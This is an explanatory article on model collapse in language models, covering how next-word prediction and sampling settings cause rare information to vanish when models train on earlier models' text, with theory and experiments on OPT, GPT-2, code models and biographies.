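# Model collapse and human expertise: what happens when language models learn from model-written text

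## How language models learn from text, and what model collapse means

Model collapse is the loss of information about an original body of data when successive models learn from the output of earlier ones. It can affect any generative model, which is a program that learns from examples of images, sound or text and produces new ones. Most of the public concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learned from text written by people. They now produce text on a large scale, and some of it ends up on the web, where developers collect much of their training text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the effect its best-known definition and warned that indiscriminate training on generated text does irreversible damage. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*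 (Xie and Hu, 2026) includes studies in which keeping human text in every round of training limited the damage, so collapse depends on how the models are trained.

### Predicting the next word

A language model takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but for most purposes one can think of them as words.

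The program writes by sampling. It draws the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds that word to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the word "Charles" is likely, and after "Charles" the word "Darwin" is likely, because the training text contains many questions with their answers. The program does not look the answer up unless the system has a search engine or another tool attached.

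The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, a program works through a large body of text one word at a time. At each position it checks the probability the model gave to the actual next word, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make that word more probable. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is about 0.8 for a word given a probability of 0.44 and about 2.5 for one given 0.08. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and a partner corrects each miss. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Much of the text for openly documented models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's snapshots of the web, with Wikipedia and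 books added.

Language models pick up knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. A model that predicts well after "The square root of 4 is" has picked up some arithmetic, and one that predicts well after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" has picked up a fact about Virginia Woolf. But pretraining treats whatever the writer put next as the right answer, so where the writer was mistaken, the adjustment moves the model towards the mistake. Jurafsky and Martin state that these training methods make text predictable and coherent but have no way to ensure that it is true. Any truth in a model's output comes in the first place from the people who wrote the training text.

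Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller and more specific material. This material includes instructions with suitable responses, and pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Even these judgements are an unreliable guide to truth. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example, adapted from a widely used preference dataset, in which the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred answer claims that all processed foods sold in bottles in the United States are called smoothies. By contrast, when a model trains on problems with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, the reward does depend on being right.

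The program can also adjust the probabilities before it draws a word, using a setting called temperature. It divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, then converts them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the likely words, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" rises to 0.95 and "that" falls almost to zero.

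Developers have good reasons to turn the temperature down. The tail of a body of text consists of the rare words, facts and forms of expression that each make up a small share of it. Each rare word is improbable, but there are so many that they come up often enough in plain sampling to produce strange sentences. Always taking the most likely word gives generic and repetitive prose, so developers settle somewhere in between, and readers mostly prefer the result. But this means the text a model produces can be less varied than the model's own estimate of the language, even before a second model learns from it.

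Researchers often measure how well a model predicts a text by its perplexity. If the model assigns probability *P* to a text of *n* tokens, the perplexity is *P* to the power −1/*n*. A model that gives every token in the text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if four tokens were equally likely at each step. Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction would score 1, but scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. Perplexity also doesn't measure the quality of the text itself, so a model can score very well on a text full of errors.

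### The loop

Synthetic data is training text written by a model. Developers sometimes generate it on purpose, partly because, as Xie and Hu note, the supply of unused human text is shrinking. It also gets into training sets by accident, when programs that gather web pages pick up model-written ones.

The accidental route is a loop in which models train on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose a nurse notices that a certain drug makes a few elderly patients dizzy and describes this on a professional forum. A model trains on that post along with billions of other pages. People ask the model about the drug, and some of them publish its answers in articles, leaflets and forum replies. A later model trains on those pages too, its users publish its answers, and the cycle continues. Each round, in which a model is trained and produces text that goes into training the next model, is called a generation.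 Unlike the nurse, who saw the patients, the later models have only text to learn from, and more and more of it may derive from what other models wrote.

Temperature alone can compound a small bias when one model learns from another's output. In the four-word example, the first model originally gave "that" a probability of 0.08, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduced it to 0.02. If a second model learns the resulting frequencies exactly and is sampled at the same temperature, "that" comes up less than once in a thousand draws. Neither model has made an error in the ordinary sense. Each reproduced the frequencies it had learned, except that the temperature setting shifted them slightly toward the more common words.

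Unlike this closed loop, the web still holds old human text and keeps gaining fresh data, meaning new writing by people about the world. Shumailov and colleagues warned that if most future models draw their training text from the web, they will inevitably learn from their predecessors' output. How much harm that does depends on the proportions of human and model-written text, especially on how much of the original text stays in the training set.

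### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as "a degenerative process affecting generations of learned generative models", in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. Models trained on the polluted data then "mis-perceive reality", meaning that the probabilities they assign drift away from those of the original data.

The definition divides collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail. In late collapse, its output settles into a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much less variance, meaning that the outputs differ much less from one another. A language model in the early stage might still describe the drug's common side effects well but no longer mention the dizziness. By the late stage, it might write nearly the same paragraph about every drug.

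Unlike late collapse, early collapse is easy to miss, because the usual scores are averages dominated by common words. If one word in every ten thousand of a test text depends on a rare fact, and a model's probability for each such word falls a hundredfold, the perplexity of the whole text rises by less than 0.05%. Yet the rare cases may matter most. Shumailov and colleagues point out that improbable events often concern marginalised groups and are vital to understanding complex systems. Much expertise also concerns rare cases, such as an unusual diagnosis, an exception to a rule, or a repair that only one kind of boiler needs.

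The definition sets no threshold for how much must be lost before "collapse" applies, and other writers have used the word differently. Xie and Hu describe it as a decline in performance as synthetic data accumulates. They report that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, but also that mixed training is safe below some limit that varies with the task. Differing definitions explain part of this apparent conflict.

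### Failures with similar names

In mode collapse, a single model's output concentrates on a few common patterns and is less varied than its training data. This can happen to a first-generation model trained only on human text, for example when fine-tuning towards preferred answers narrows a chatbot's style. Because mode collapse and model collapse can both make text monotonous, a chatbot's repeated phrases are weak evidence that it learned from other chatbots.

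Overfitting is also a problem with a single model and its data. An overfitted model reproduces the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new text. A collapsed model may fit its training set well, but that set no longer resembles what people originally wrote. Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from two further problems. In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task overwrites what a model learned from an old one. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants harmful examples, whereas model collapse can happen without an attacker.

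Hallucination usually means factually wrong text from a model, especially invented people or facts. The term describes individual statements, whereas model collapse is a change in the whole spread of what a model is likely to produce. A model can hallucinate even if it was trained entirely on human text, and it can lose part of the tail before it produces anything false.

Knowledge collapse affects people rather than models. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, use the term in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* for a long-run outcome in which a community's general knowledge vanishes because accurate advice from AI has removed the reason to learn. General knowledge here means knowledge that is useful to everyone in a field, as opposed to knowledge of one's own case. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026),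 a short summary of the work, gives the example of investing, where people need to know both how shares and bonds behave and how much risk they can tolerate. They usually learn the two together, and this adds to the knowledge that everyone else can draw on.

Either collapse could happen without the other. A laboratory can train a model on its own output until it produces gibberish without reducing what the public knows, and a society could stop learning while it consulted a model that never degraded. But the two are connected through the training text. Acemoglu and colleagues treat human effort and discovery as an input to AI, since without them a model would have too little valuable material to learn from. That supply is already falling in some places. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal of their model, cites a documented 25% decline in public knowledge sharing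 on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions.

### What keeps the text true?

People increasingly ask language models questions they would once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or an experienced colleague. The models can answer because they learned from what such people wrote. If models stand in for these experts, it is unclear what will keep the text that models learn from accurate.

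Part of the answer depends on whether copying loses information, and how fast. Researchers can settle this statistical question through proof and experiment without asking whether any sentence is true, since a chain of models trained on fairy tales could collapse just as one trained on medical records could.

When a language model loses a rare fact, it may produce a false answer in its place. The model assigns probabilities to the next word whatever the question, so it may give a more common answer in equally fluent prose. The reader then has no visible sign of the loss, as they would with pages torn out of an encyclopedia. The model may instead admit ignorance, if its training has made that the likely continuation.

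Even if each model loses some information from the text it learns from, successive models can stay close to the facts if people keep checking their output against the world and writing down what they find. The economic model of knowledge collapse gives a reason to expect less of this work. So does the evidence on what Jurafsky and Martin call de-skilling, in which people who rely on a language model for a task become worse at it, and presumably worse at noticing the model's mistakes. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, replies that Acemoglu and colleagues have left out older specialists who maintain knowledge for the sake of dependants and apprentices, and who keep doing so even when a machine makes learning less rewarding for the young. If there are enough of these specialists, the corrections need not stop, but they will reach the next model only if somebody records them and they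 enter its training text.

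## Why repeated copying loses rare information first

A chain of models that learns only from its own output loses information, even if each model copies its training text as faithfully as it can. Rare items usually disappear first. Both effects follow mostly from the arithmetic of sampling.

### One generation, step by step

In each generation, one model writes text and the next learns from it. Shumailov and colleagues identify three types of error that this process can introduce.

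Statistical approximation error arises because the sample is finite. A fair coin tossed 100 times seldom lands heads exactly 50 times, so a model trained only on those tosses would usually treat the coin as slightly biased. Shumailov and colleagues consider this error the main source of collapse. The error shrinks as the sample grows and would disappear with an infinite sample.

The new model may also be too simple for the data, a problem called functional expressivity error. Suppose a shop's parcels arrive either the next day or two weeks later. A single bell curve fitted to the delivery times peaks at about a week, when hardly any parcels arrive, and more data will not fix this. On its own, this error would distort the data only once, because the next generation's data would come from a bell curve, which another bell curve can match perfectly.

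Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure. Adjusting parameters gradually favours some solutions over others, and the penalty that training minimises may be a poor measure of what the developer wants. This error would remain even with unlimited text and a model flexible enough to fit anything.

The errors can offset or reinforce one another. A more flexible model can fit the real pattern more closely, but it can also fit chance features of its sample, which the next generation then learns as part of the pattern.

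### Copying a list of facts

Finite sampling can make a body of text lose content even without the other two errors. To isolate its effect, suppose each new model copies perfectly, counting how often each item occurs in its training text and using those frequencies as its probabilities. An item can be a word, a fact or anything else countable.

Suppose that one of 1,000 reports about the drug that makes a few elderly patients dizzy mentions the dizziness. The first model therefore gives such a report a probability of 1/1,000. When it writes 1,000 new reports, each has a 0.999 chance of leaving the dizziness out, so the chance that all of them do is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. In general, an item of probability *q* is missing from a sample of *M* items with probability (1 − *q*)^*M*, which is close to 37% for any large *M* when *q* is 1/*M*. A side effect that ten of the original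 reports mention has only about one chance in 23,000 of disappearing in the same step.

The dizziness therefore gets through the first generation with a probability of about 63%. To find its chances after that, treat each mention in the new text as the start of a separate line of descent, with the same prospects as the original mention. Let *s*(*k*) be the probability that a line lasts *k* generations. The first generation produces one mention on average, so it produces *s*(*k*) mentions on average whose lines last another *k* generations. For rare items the number of such mentions closely follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of getting none is e to the power of minus the average. This gives the rule

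*s*(*k* + 1) = 1 − e^(−*s*(*k*)), with *s*(0) = 1.

The successive values are 63%, 47%, 37% and so on, down to 14% after twelve generations. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove a general version for an item with any number of copies in the original text. For a large body of text, their formula gives these chances of survival:

| Copies in the original text | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 12 | After 100 |
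|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 47% | 14% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 77% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

How long an item lasts is roughly proportional to its original count. An item that starts with ten copies has an even chance of lasting about 27 generations, and one that starts with a hundred has an even chance of lasting about 286.

Nothing in this process selects against rare items. Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that an item's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, while random variation around it builds up. Biologists call this genetic drift. If only 14% of single mentions have descendants after twelve generations, the surviving lines must average about seven mentions each to keep the overall average at one. So a chain of models will probably lose any mention of the dizziness,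 but if it doesn't, it will probably exaggerate how common it is.

An item's count can rise or fall as long as it is above zero. Once it reaches zero, the copier gives the item a probability of zero, so no later sample can contain it and no later model can learn it. Common items can disappear the same way, but much more slowly. Each generation has some chance, however small, of producing a sample made up of a single item. Given enough generations, this is certain to happen, and every later sample contains only that item. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call this total collapse and prove that a chain without human text cannot avoid it.

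Their proof also gives the probability of each outcome. An item that starts with probability *q* has an expected share of *q* throughout. Its final share is either one or zero, so it must be one with probability *q* for the average to equal *q*. The dizziness would therefore be the only item left in one chain out of a thousand.

Neural networks copy imperfectly. They spread a little probability over words they have never seen in a given place, so a lost item can turn up again by chance, but nothing in the training text would distinguish it from the network's false guesses. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) measured how far small trained networks depart from pure resampling. Two networks that generate sequences spread probability in this way. They collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts and kept producing variants that had never been in the data. A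 network that generates images instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained on its own pictures of handwritten digits, it went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

### Why the spread of a bell curve shrinks to nothing

The usual simple model for measurements, such as blood pressures or sentence lengths, is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Its two parameters are the mean and the variance, which measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. In the Gaussian version of the loop, a program draws *n* numbers from a bell curve, estimates the mean and variance from them, and draws the next *n* numbers from a curve with the estimated values.

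The standard estimate of the variance is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but its errors don't cancel out over the generations because they multiply. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1 (a chi-squared variable with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by *n* − 1). For example, a 50% fall and a 50% rise, in either order, leave 75% of the starting value.

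Suppose the variance starts at 1 and the next five generations multiply it by 1.4, 0.6, 1.2, 0.5 and 1.3. These factors average exactly 1, but the variance becomes 1.40, 0.84, 1.01, 0.50 and then 0.66, so a third of it is lost even though the estimates were right on average. If the same five factors kept recurring, 1.5% would remain after fifty generations. With real samples of ten numbers, the variance shrinks slightly faster, by about 11% per generation in a typical chain, to 0.32 after ten generations and 0.003 after fifty. The average variance across a great many chains would still be 1, but only because a few chains would have reached enormous values.

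Shumailov and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. The original data can have any distribution, as long as their sample variance is above zero. Each generation fits a Gaussian using the unbiased estimates, draws a sample of fixed size from it, and passes on only that sample, so no original data remain. As the number of generations grows without limit, two things follow:

- the fitted variance goes to zero with probability 1;
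- the expected squared distance between the fitted distribution and the original one goes to infinity.

The distance here is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

The fitted mean takes a random step in each generation, and its average squared distance from the true mean, taken over many chains, grows without limit. Within any one chain, however, the steps get smaller as the variance shrinks, and Suresh and colleagues show that the mean settles at a finite value. A chain therefore usually ends as a narrow spike a finite distance away from the true mean.

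The fixed sample size matters more. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Ott (2025) proves that collapse happens unless the data are kept or the sample grows fast enough from one generation to the next. Growth in proportion to the number of generations is too slow, because a typical chain with samples of size *n* loses about 1/*n* of its variance per generation, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the fitted parameters as a random walk and also identifies the schedule of sample sizes as the most important influence on where the walk ends up.

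A bell curve loses its extremes long before it narrows to a spike. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls by only 10%, values more than three original standard deviations from the mean become about a third as common. With samples of 100, the standard deviation in a typical chain takes about 21 generations to fall by 10% and about 450 to fall by 90%.

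### How long collapse takes

The gap between early and late losses also appears with words and facts, where it can be far wider. Seddik and colleagues track the probability that two random draws from a model match. One minus this probability is a measure of diversity. With *n* reports per generation, its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each generation. With 1,000 reports, diversity falls by about 1% in twelve generations and takes nearly 700 generations to halve. In those twelve generations, a fact mentioned only once has an 86% chance of vanishing.

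Rare facts disappear faster than common ones because sampling noise is larger relative to a small count. The count of a fact expected to appear a million times will typically be off by about a thousand, or 0.1%, while the count of a fact expected to appear once will typically be off by about one, or 100%, so that fact may be missing entirely. Measures of overall diversity, like perplexity, mostly reflect common items, so they hardly change as rare ones disappear.

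Total collapse takes longer still. Seddik and colleagues prove that the expected time is between the order of *n* and the order of *n*² generations, where *n* is the sample size. In one of their examples, the starting distribution covers 52 words, and two random draws give the same word one time in ten. With a sample of 1,000, their formulas give a range of about 900 to about 900,000 generations, though their simulations suggest the true figure is near the lower end.

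Suresh and colleagues conclude that relatively frequent words and phrases may survive a very large number of rounds of copying. With 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 3.1 405B, halving the diversity of single words by resampling alone would take about ten trillion rounds. But a fact that appears once has a 37% chance of being lost in the first round, whether the body of text holds a thousand items or a trillion. A larger body of text protects a fact only if it contains more copies of it. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for when the first item will disappear. In a simple self-training experiment, that moment coincided with the onset of collapse.

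The total size of the text also overstates the protection because a language model predicts each word from its context, so what matters is how many examples of that context the text contains. The web may hold trillions of words but only twenty sentences about how a particular drug affects people over eighty. For the words that follow in those sentences, *n* is 20, and diversity would halve in about fourteen generations. Seddik and colleagues likewise point out that with many contexts and few examples of each, total collapse within any one of them can come fairly quickly.

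Riis illustrates this with an experiment on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. When the model has no record of what follows a pair, it falls back on the last word alone. As it trained on its own output, rare pairs disappeared and it fell back more often. Words could survive even when the model could no longer reproduce the phrases that had contained them. The prose stayed fluent but became more generic. Large neural networks share what they learn between similar contexts, which should soften the effect, and Riis does not claim that they follow the simple model exactly.

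### Settings that favour likely words

The calculations so far assume that the program samples from a model's probabilities unchanged. In practice, it usually shifts them towards the likely words, so rare words tend to appear less often than the original probabilities imply.

As in the earlier four-word example, the effect of a low temperature compounds over the generations. Even at a temperature of 0.9, a word that starts out ten times as likely as another becomes about 740 times as likely after ten generations. More text would not prevent this, because it happens even with infinite samples.

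Other settings remove rare words outright. Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable words at each step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes top-*p* or nucleus sampling as a more flexible variant, which keeps the smallest set of words whose combined probability passes a threshold such as 0.95. A word that falls below the cut-off everywhere it could appear cannot get into the next training text, however long that text is. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. Beam search extends several candidate passages side by side and outputs the one with the highest overall probability. Neither of these last two methods involves chance, so they give the same output each time for the same opening.

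In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared six of these methods on two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They started from Wikipedia articles. In each generation, the current model wrote continuations of human-written openings, and the next model was trained on those continuations. The diversity score below is higher when a text repeats fewer runs of two to four words. The human articles score 89. The initial perplexity was about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2.

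| Method | GPT-2 diversity, generation 0 → 9 | GPT-2 perplexity, generation 9 | SmolLM2 diversity, generation 0 → 9 | SmolLM2 perplexity, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 → 1 | 83 | 7 → 3 | 90 |
| Beam search | 17 → 11 | 78 | 7 → 3 | 89 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 88 → 25 | 45 | 83 → 24 | 24 |
| Top-*k* (*k* = 50) | 85 → 70 | 48 | 83 → 57 | 19 |
| Nucleus (0.95) | 92 → 87 | 49 | 87 → 47 | 22 |
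| Plain sampling | 95 → 100 | 59 | 91 → 92 | 15 |

Greedy decoding and beam search damaged the models' predictions the most, and the text they produced was highly repetitive from the start. With random sampling at a temperature of 0.9, both models lost about 70% of their diversity, even though that temperature is only slightly below the neutral setting of 1.

Plain sampling preserved diversity, but its effect on text quality depended on the model. SmolLM2 degraded very little over nine rounds. With GPT-2, plain sampling led to the worst perplexity of any method that uses chance, and the text no longer resembled human writing. Its diversity score was near-perfect because the text had become erratic and rarely repeated itself. Sampling from all possible words avoids the repetition caused by favouring likely ones, but it lets a weak model's improbable mistakes into the next training set.

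In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations at a range of temperatures around the neutral setting of 1. At 0.70, the vocabulary shrank and the most common words took up a larger share of the text. At 1.25, the vocabulary grew and their share fell. At exactly 1, the last model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first in a text of 13,000 words, yet the most common words also took up a smaller share. Resampling alone would explain the lost words, but it should also make two randomly drawn words match more often, and here they matched less often. GPT-2 may have departed from the simple theory because it spread probability in the way Gilestro observed, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The vocabulary stopped shrinking only at a temperature of about 1.035. Raising the temperature is not a general cure, however. Srivastava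 cites a proof by Marchi and colleagues that, without enough fresh data, repeated retraining at any temperature other than 1 ends either in a handful of outputs or in uniform noise.

The best-known experiment on collapse in language models probably shows a faster decline than the same loop would with the settings chatbots use, because Shumailov and colleagues generated their training text with a five-way beam search. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search as of 2026, partly because it produces such uniform text. In the comparison by Drayson and colleagues, beam search raised GPT-2's perplexity by 49 points in nine generations, while the methods that use chance raised it by 15 to 29 points.

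## What experiments on successive language models found

In theory, sampling alone will make a closed chain of models lose rare items. Trained networks also make other mistakes, and only experiments can show how the two effects combine. Researchers have run such chains on encyclopedia articles, stories, computer programs and biographies. Nearly all the chains got worse in some way, but what they lost, and how quickly, depended heavily on the experiment's design.

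### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues published their experiment in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and for each block the fine-tuned model generated the next 64 tokens using five-way beam search. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. A perfect model would have reproduced the articles. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

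They judged each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. Later generations, trained only on generated text, scored 20 to 28 points higher than the first fine-tuned model, or roughly 54 to 62. That is much worse, but still far better than the original OPT-125m, so these later models had learned part of the task from generated text alone.

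In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original human text, and the decline was minor. The human text probably explains most of the difference, but the models in this version also made ten passes through their training data instead of five, which may have affected the result.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the text that later generations wrote. Over time, the first model gave a high probability to more of the passages, as one would expect if the tail was disappearing. But the later text also included passages so improbable that the first model would never have produced them. Later models therefore learned from text that was more uniform but also contained new errors.

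Much of the generated text was repetitive, so the researchers tested whether repetition was causing the decline. They ran the experiment again with a penalty on words the model had already used, and perplexity doubled. The penalty led the models to write less likely continuations, which made worse training text.

In the experiment's most famous example, the prompt was a passage about who designed medieval parish church towers. Generation 0, the model trained on real articles, continued with more church architecture. Generation 1 wrote about St Peter's Basilica in Rome, a second St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and Pope Innocent III. Generation 5 listed languages that something had been translated into. Generation 9 wrote about a place with some of the world's largest populations of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits.

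The example shows what badly degraded text looks like. The sentences are still grammatical, but the passage has lost its subject and become a list of jackrabbits. Black-tailed and white-tailed ones exist, and the other colours just continue the pattern. The researchers picked this single prompt as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the text got this bad. It is also weak evidence that collapse makes a truthful model untruthful, because generation 0 had already described an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century". Testing whether accuracy falls would require questions with known answers, which this experiment did not include.

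### Words, sentence structure and meaning

A chain of models can lose variety long before it produces nonsense. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately. They used OPT-350M, a larger relative of OPT-125m, on three tasks: summarising news articles, completing the abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and writing stories from short prompts. Each of the six generations started from a fresh copy of the model. The first trained on human text, and each later one trained only on text from the generation before it.

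The table gives each measure's value for human text, generation 1 and generation 6. The first measure is the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct. The other two are average distances between pairs of sentences, which Guo and colleagues computed after converting each sentence's grammar or meaning into numbers.

| Task | Distinct three-word sequences | Sentence structure | Meaning |
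|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

The text lost much of its variety in generation 1, before any model had trained on generated text. For stories, that generation removed far more distinct word sequences than the next five combined. The sampling settings probably explain some of this loss, since Guo and colleagues used temperatures between 0.3 and 0.7 and excluded the less likely words.

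Guo and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the decline was greatest for stories, the most open-ended task. Between generations 1 and 6, sentence structure lost about half its variety in both stories and news summaries, while the abstracts lost the largest share of their distinct word sequences. The abstracts also show how a common feature of human writing can become exaggerated. Human authors often include a link to their data or code, and by the fifth generation, one abstract contained five links.

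Meaning hardly became less varied, though the sentences within a text fitted together less well.

Guo and colleagues then tried two changes on the story task. First, they used a program that rates how acceptable a sentence sounds to remove the worst 20% of the generated text. This made the decline much steeper, because such programs tend to rate ordinary sentences higher. They also tried adding human stories that no earlier model had seen, about one for every four generated ones, which slowed the decline only slightly. The 10% of human text in the OPT-125m experiment seems to have helped far more, but Shumailov and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human writing, whereas Guo and colleagues measured how varied a model's own writing is.

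### Starting afresh or carrying on

Guo and colleagues started every generation from a fresh copy of the same pretrained model. A developer could instead keep training the previous generation's model, so that its parameters carry over along with its text. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches over 50 generations of OPT-125m. Each model wrote one continuation for each of 1,000 passages of software documentation, and the next model trained only on those continuations. They generated the text at a temperature of 1, with nucleus sampling at 0.95.

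Gu and colleagues measured the damage by giving every generation the same prompts and converting each answer into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They made these vectors the columns of a matrix *M* and calculated log det(*MM*ᵀ). This is the sum of the logarithms of 384 eigenvalues, each of which measures how far the answers spread in one direction, so the sum falls if the answers become alike.

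After 50 generations, the logarithmic measure of spread had fallen by 151 in the chain that restarted each time and by 1,537 in the chain that carried its parameters forward. Dividing by 384 and undoing the logarithm shows that the spread in a typical direction shrank by about a third in the first chain and by 98% in the second.

The two chains were still close after five generations, when the restarted chain had fallen by 139 and the other by 127. The restarted chain then levelled off, moving between about −108 and −181 for the remaining 45 generations. The other chain fell to −656 by generation 11, recovered to −266 by generation 16 and fell to −1,223 by generation 20. It returned briefly to −305 at generation 35 and reached its lowest point, −2,192, at generation 42. Gu and colleagues ran each chain once, so the tenfold gap at the end depends partly on when they stopped. But the chain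 that carried its parameters forward scored lower in every generation from the sixth onwards.

Simple word counts show a smaller gap. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 73% to 33% with restarts and from 72% to 25% without them. But the chain without restarts relied much more on a few stock phrases. Gu and colleagues estimate that two phrases drawn at random from its final text would match about 10% of the time, compared with 1.3% in the restarted chain.

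Restarting from the pretrained model probably helps because OPT-125m was pretrained on human text. Each fresh copy retains what it learned from that text, so losses pass to the next model only through the generated text.

Gu and colleagues found that meaning became less varied even with restarts, whereas Guo and colleagues found it nearly stable. Their measures are sensitive to different kinds of variation. An average distance mostly reflects the biggest differences between texts, such as their topics. A sum of logarithms falls by the same amount when the spread halves in any direction, whether that direction accounts for much of the variation or little. If the minor kinds of variation disappear first, the sum of logarithms will show the loss much sooner than the average distance.

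### Programs and biographies

Decline is easier to interpret in computer programs, because a test can show whether a program works. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds, with 5,000 programs in each round. The table shows how often a single attempt solved a problem in two standard test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The filtered column gives the best HumanEval+ result among the filters they tried.

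| Model (parameters) | HumanEval+, start | After 5 rounds, unfiltered | After 5 rounds, filtered | MBPP+, start | After 5 rounds, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 10.4% | 29.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 12.2% | 58.2% | 8.2% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 49.2% | 17.2% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 38.8% | 21.4% |

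One filter accepted only programs that compile, meaning they are valid Python code. Another rejected short or repetitive programs, and two more used the model's own scores for its programs. Every model finished below its starting level with every filter. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of usable programs in the training set from 33% to 90%, but the model still lost 77% of its score on the original HumanEval test, compared with 89% without a filter. The check could not detect valid code that gives the wrong answer.

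In one case, the model rated its own programs as good or bad, and the ratings rose while the programs got worse. Song and colleagues also tried adding 5% of fresh, verified material to programs that had passed a filter. This did not help. The model kept 18% of its starting score with the addition and 25% without it. These are single runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

The chains can also strengthen stereotypes. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies from the first 30 tokens of the real ones, and the next generation trained on these new biographies. To measure bias, the researchers had each model read real biographies and choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician.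 They then scored the gap between men and women in how often the model chose correctly.

Over five rounds, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 when the parameters carried over and to 17.9 when each round started afresh. The changes mostly followed existing associations, with the models getting relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. Restarting protected general knowledge more than fairness. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects such as science, law and medicine, the score fell from 42% to 32% with carried-over parameters, but only to 39% with restarts.

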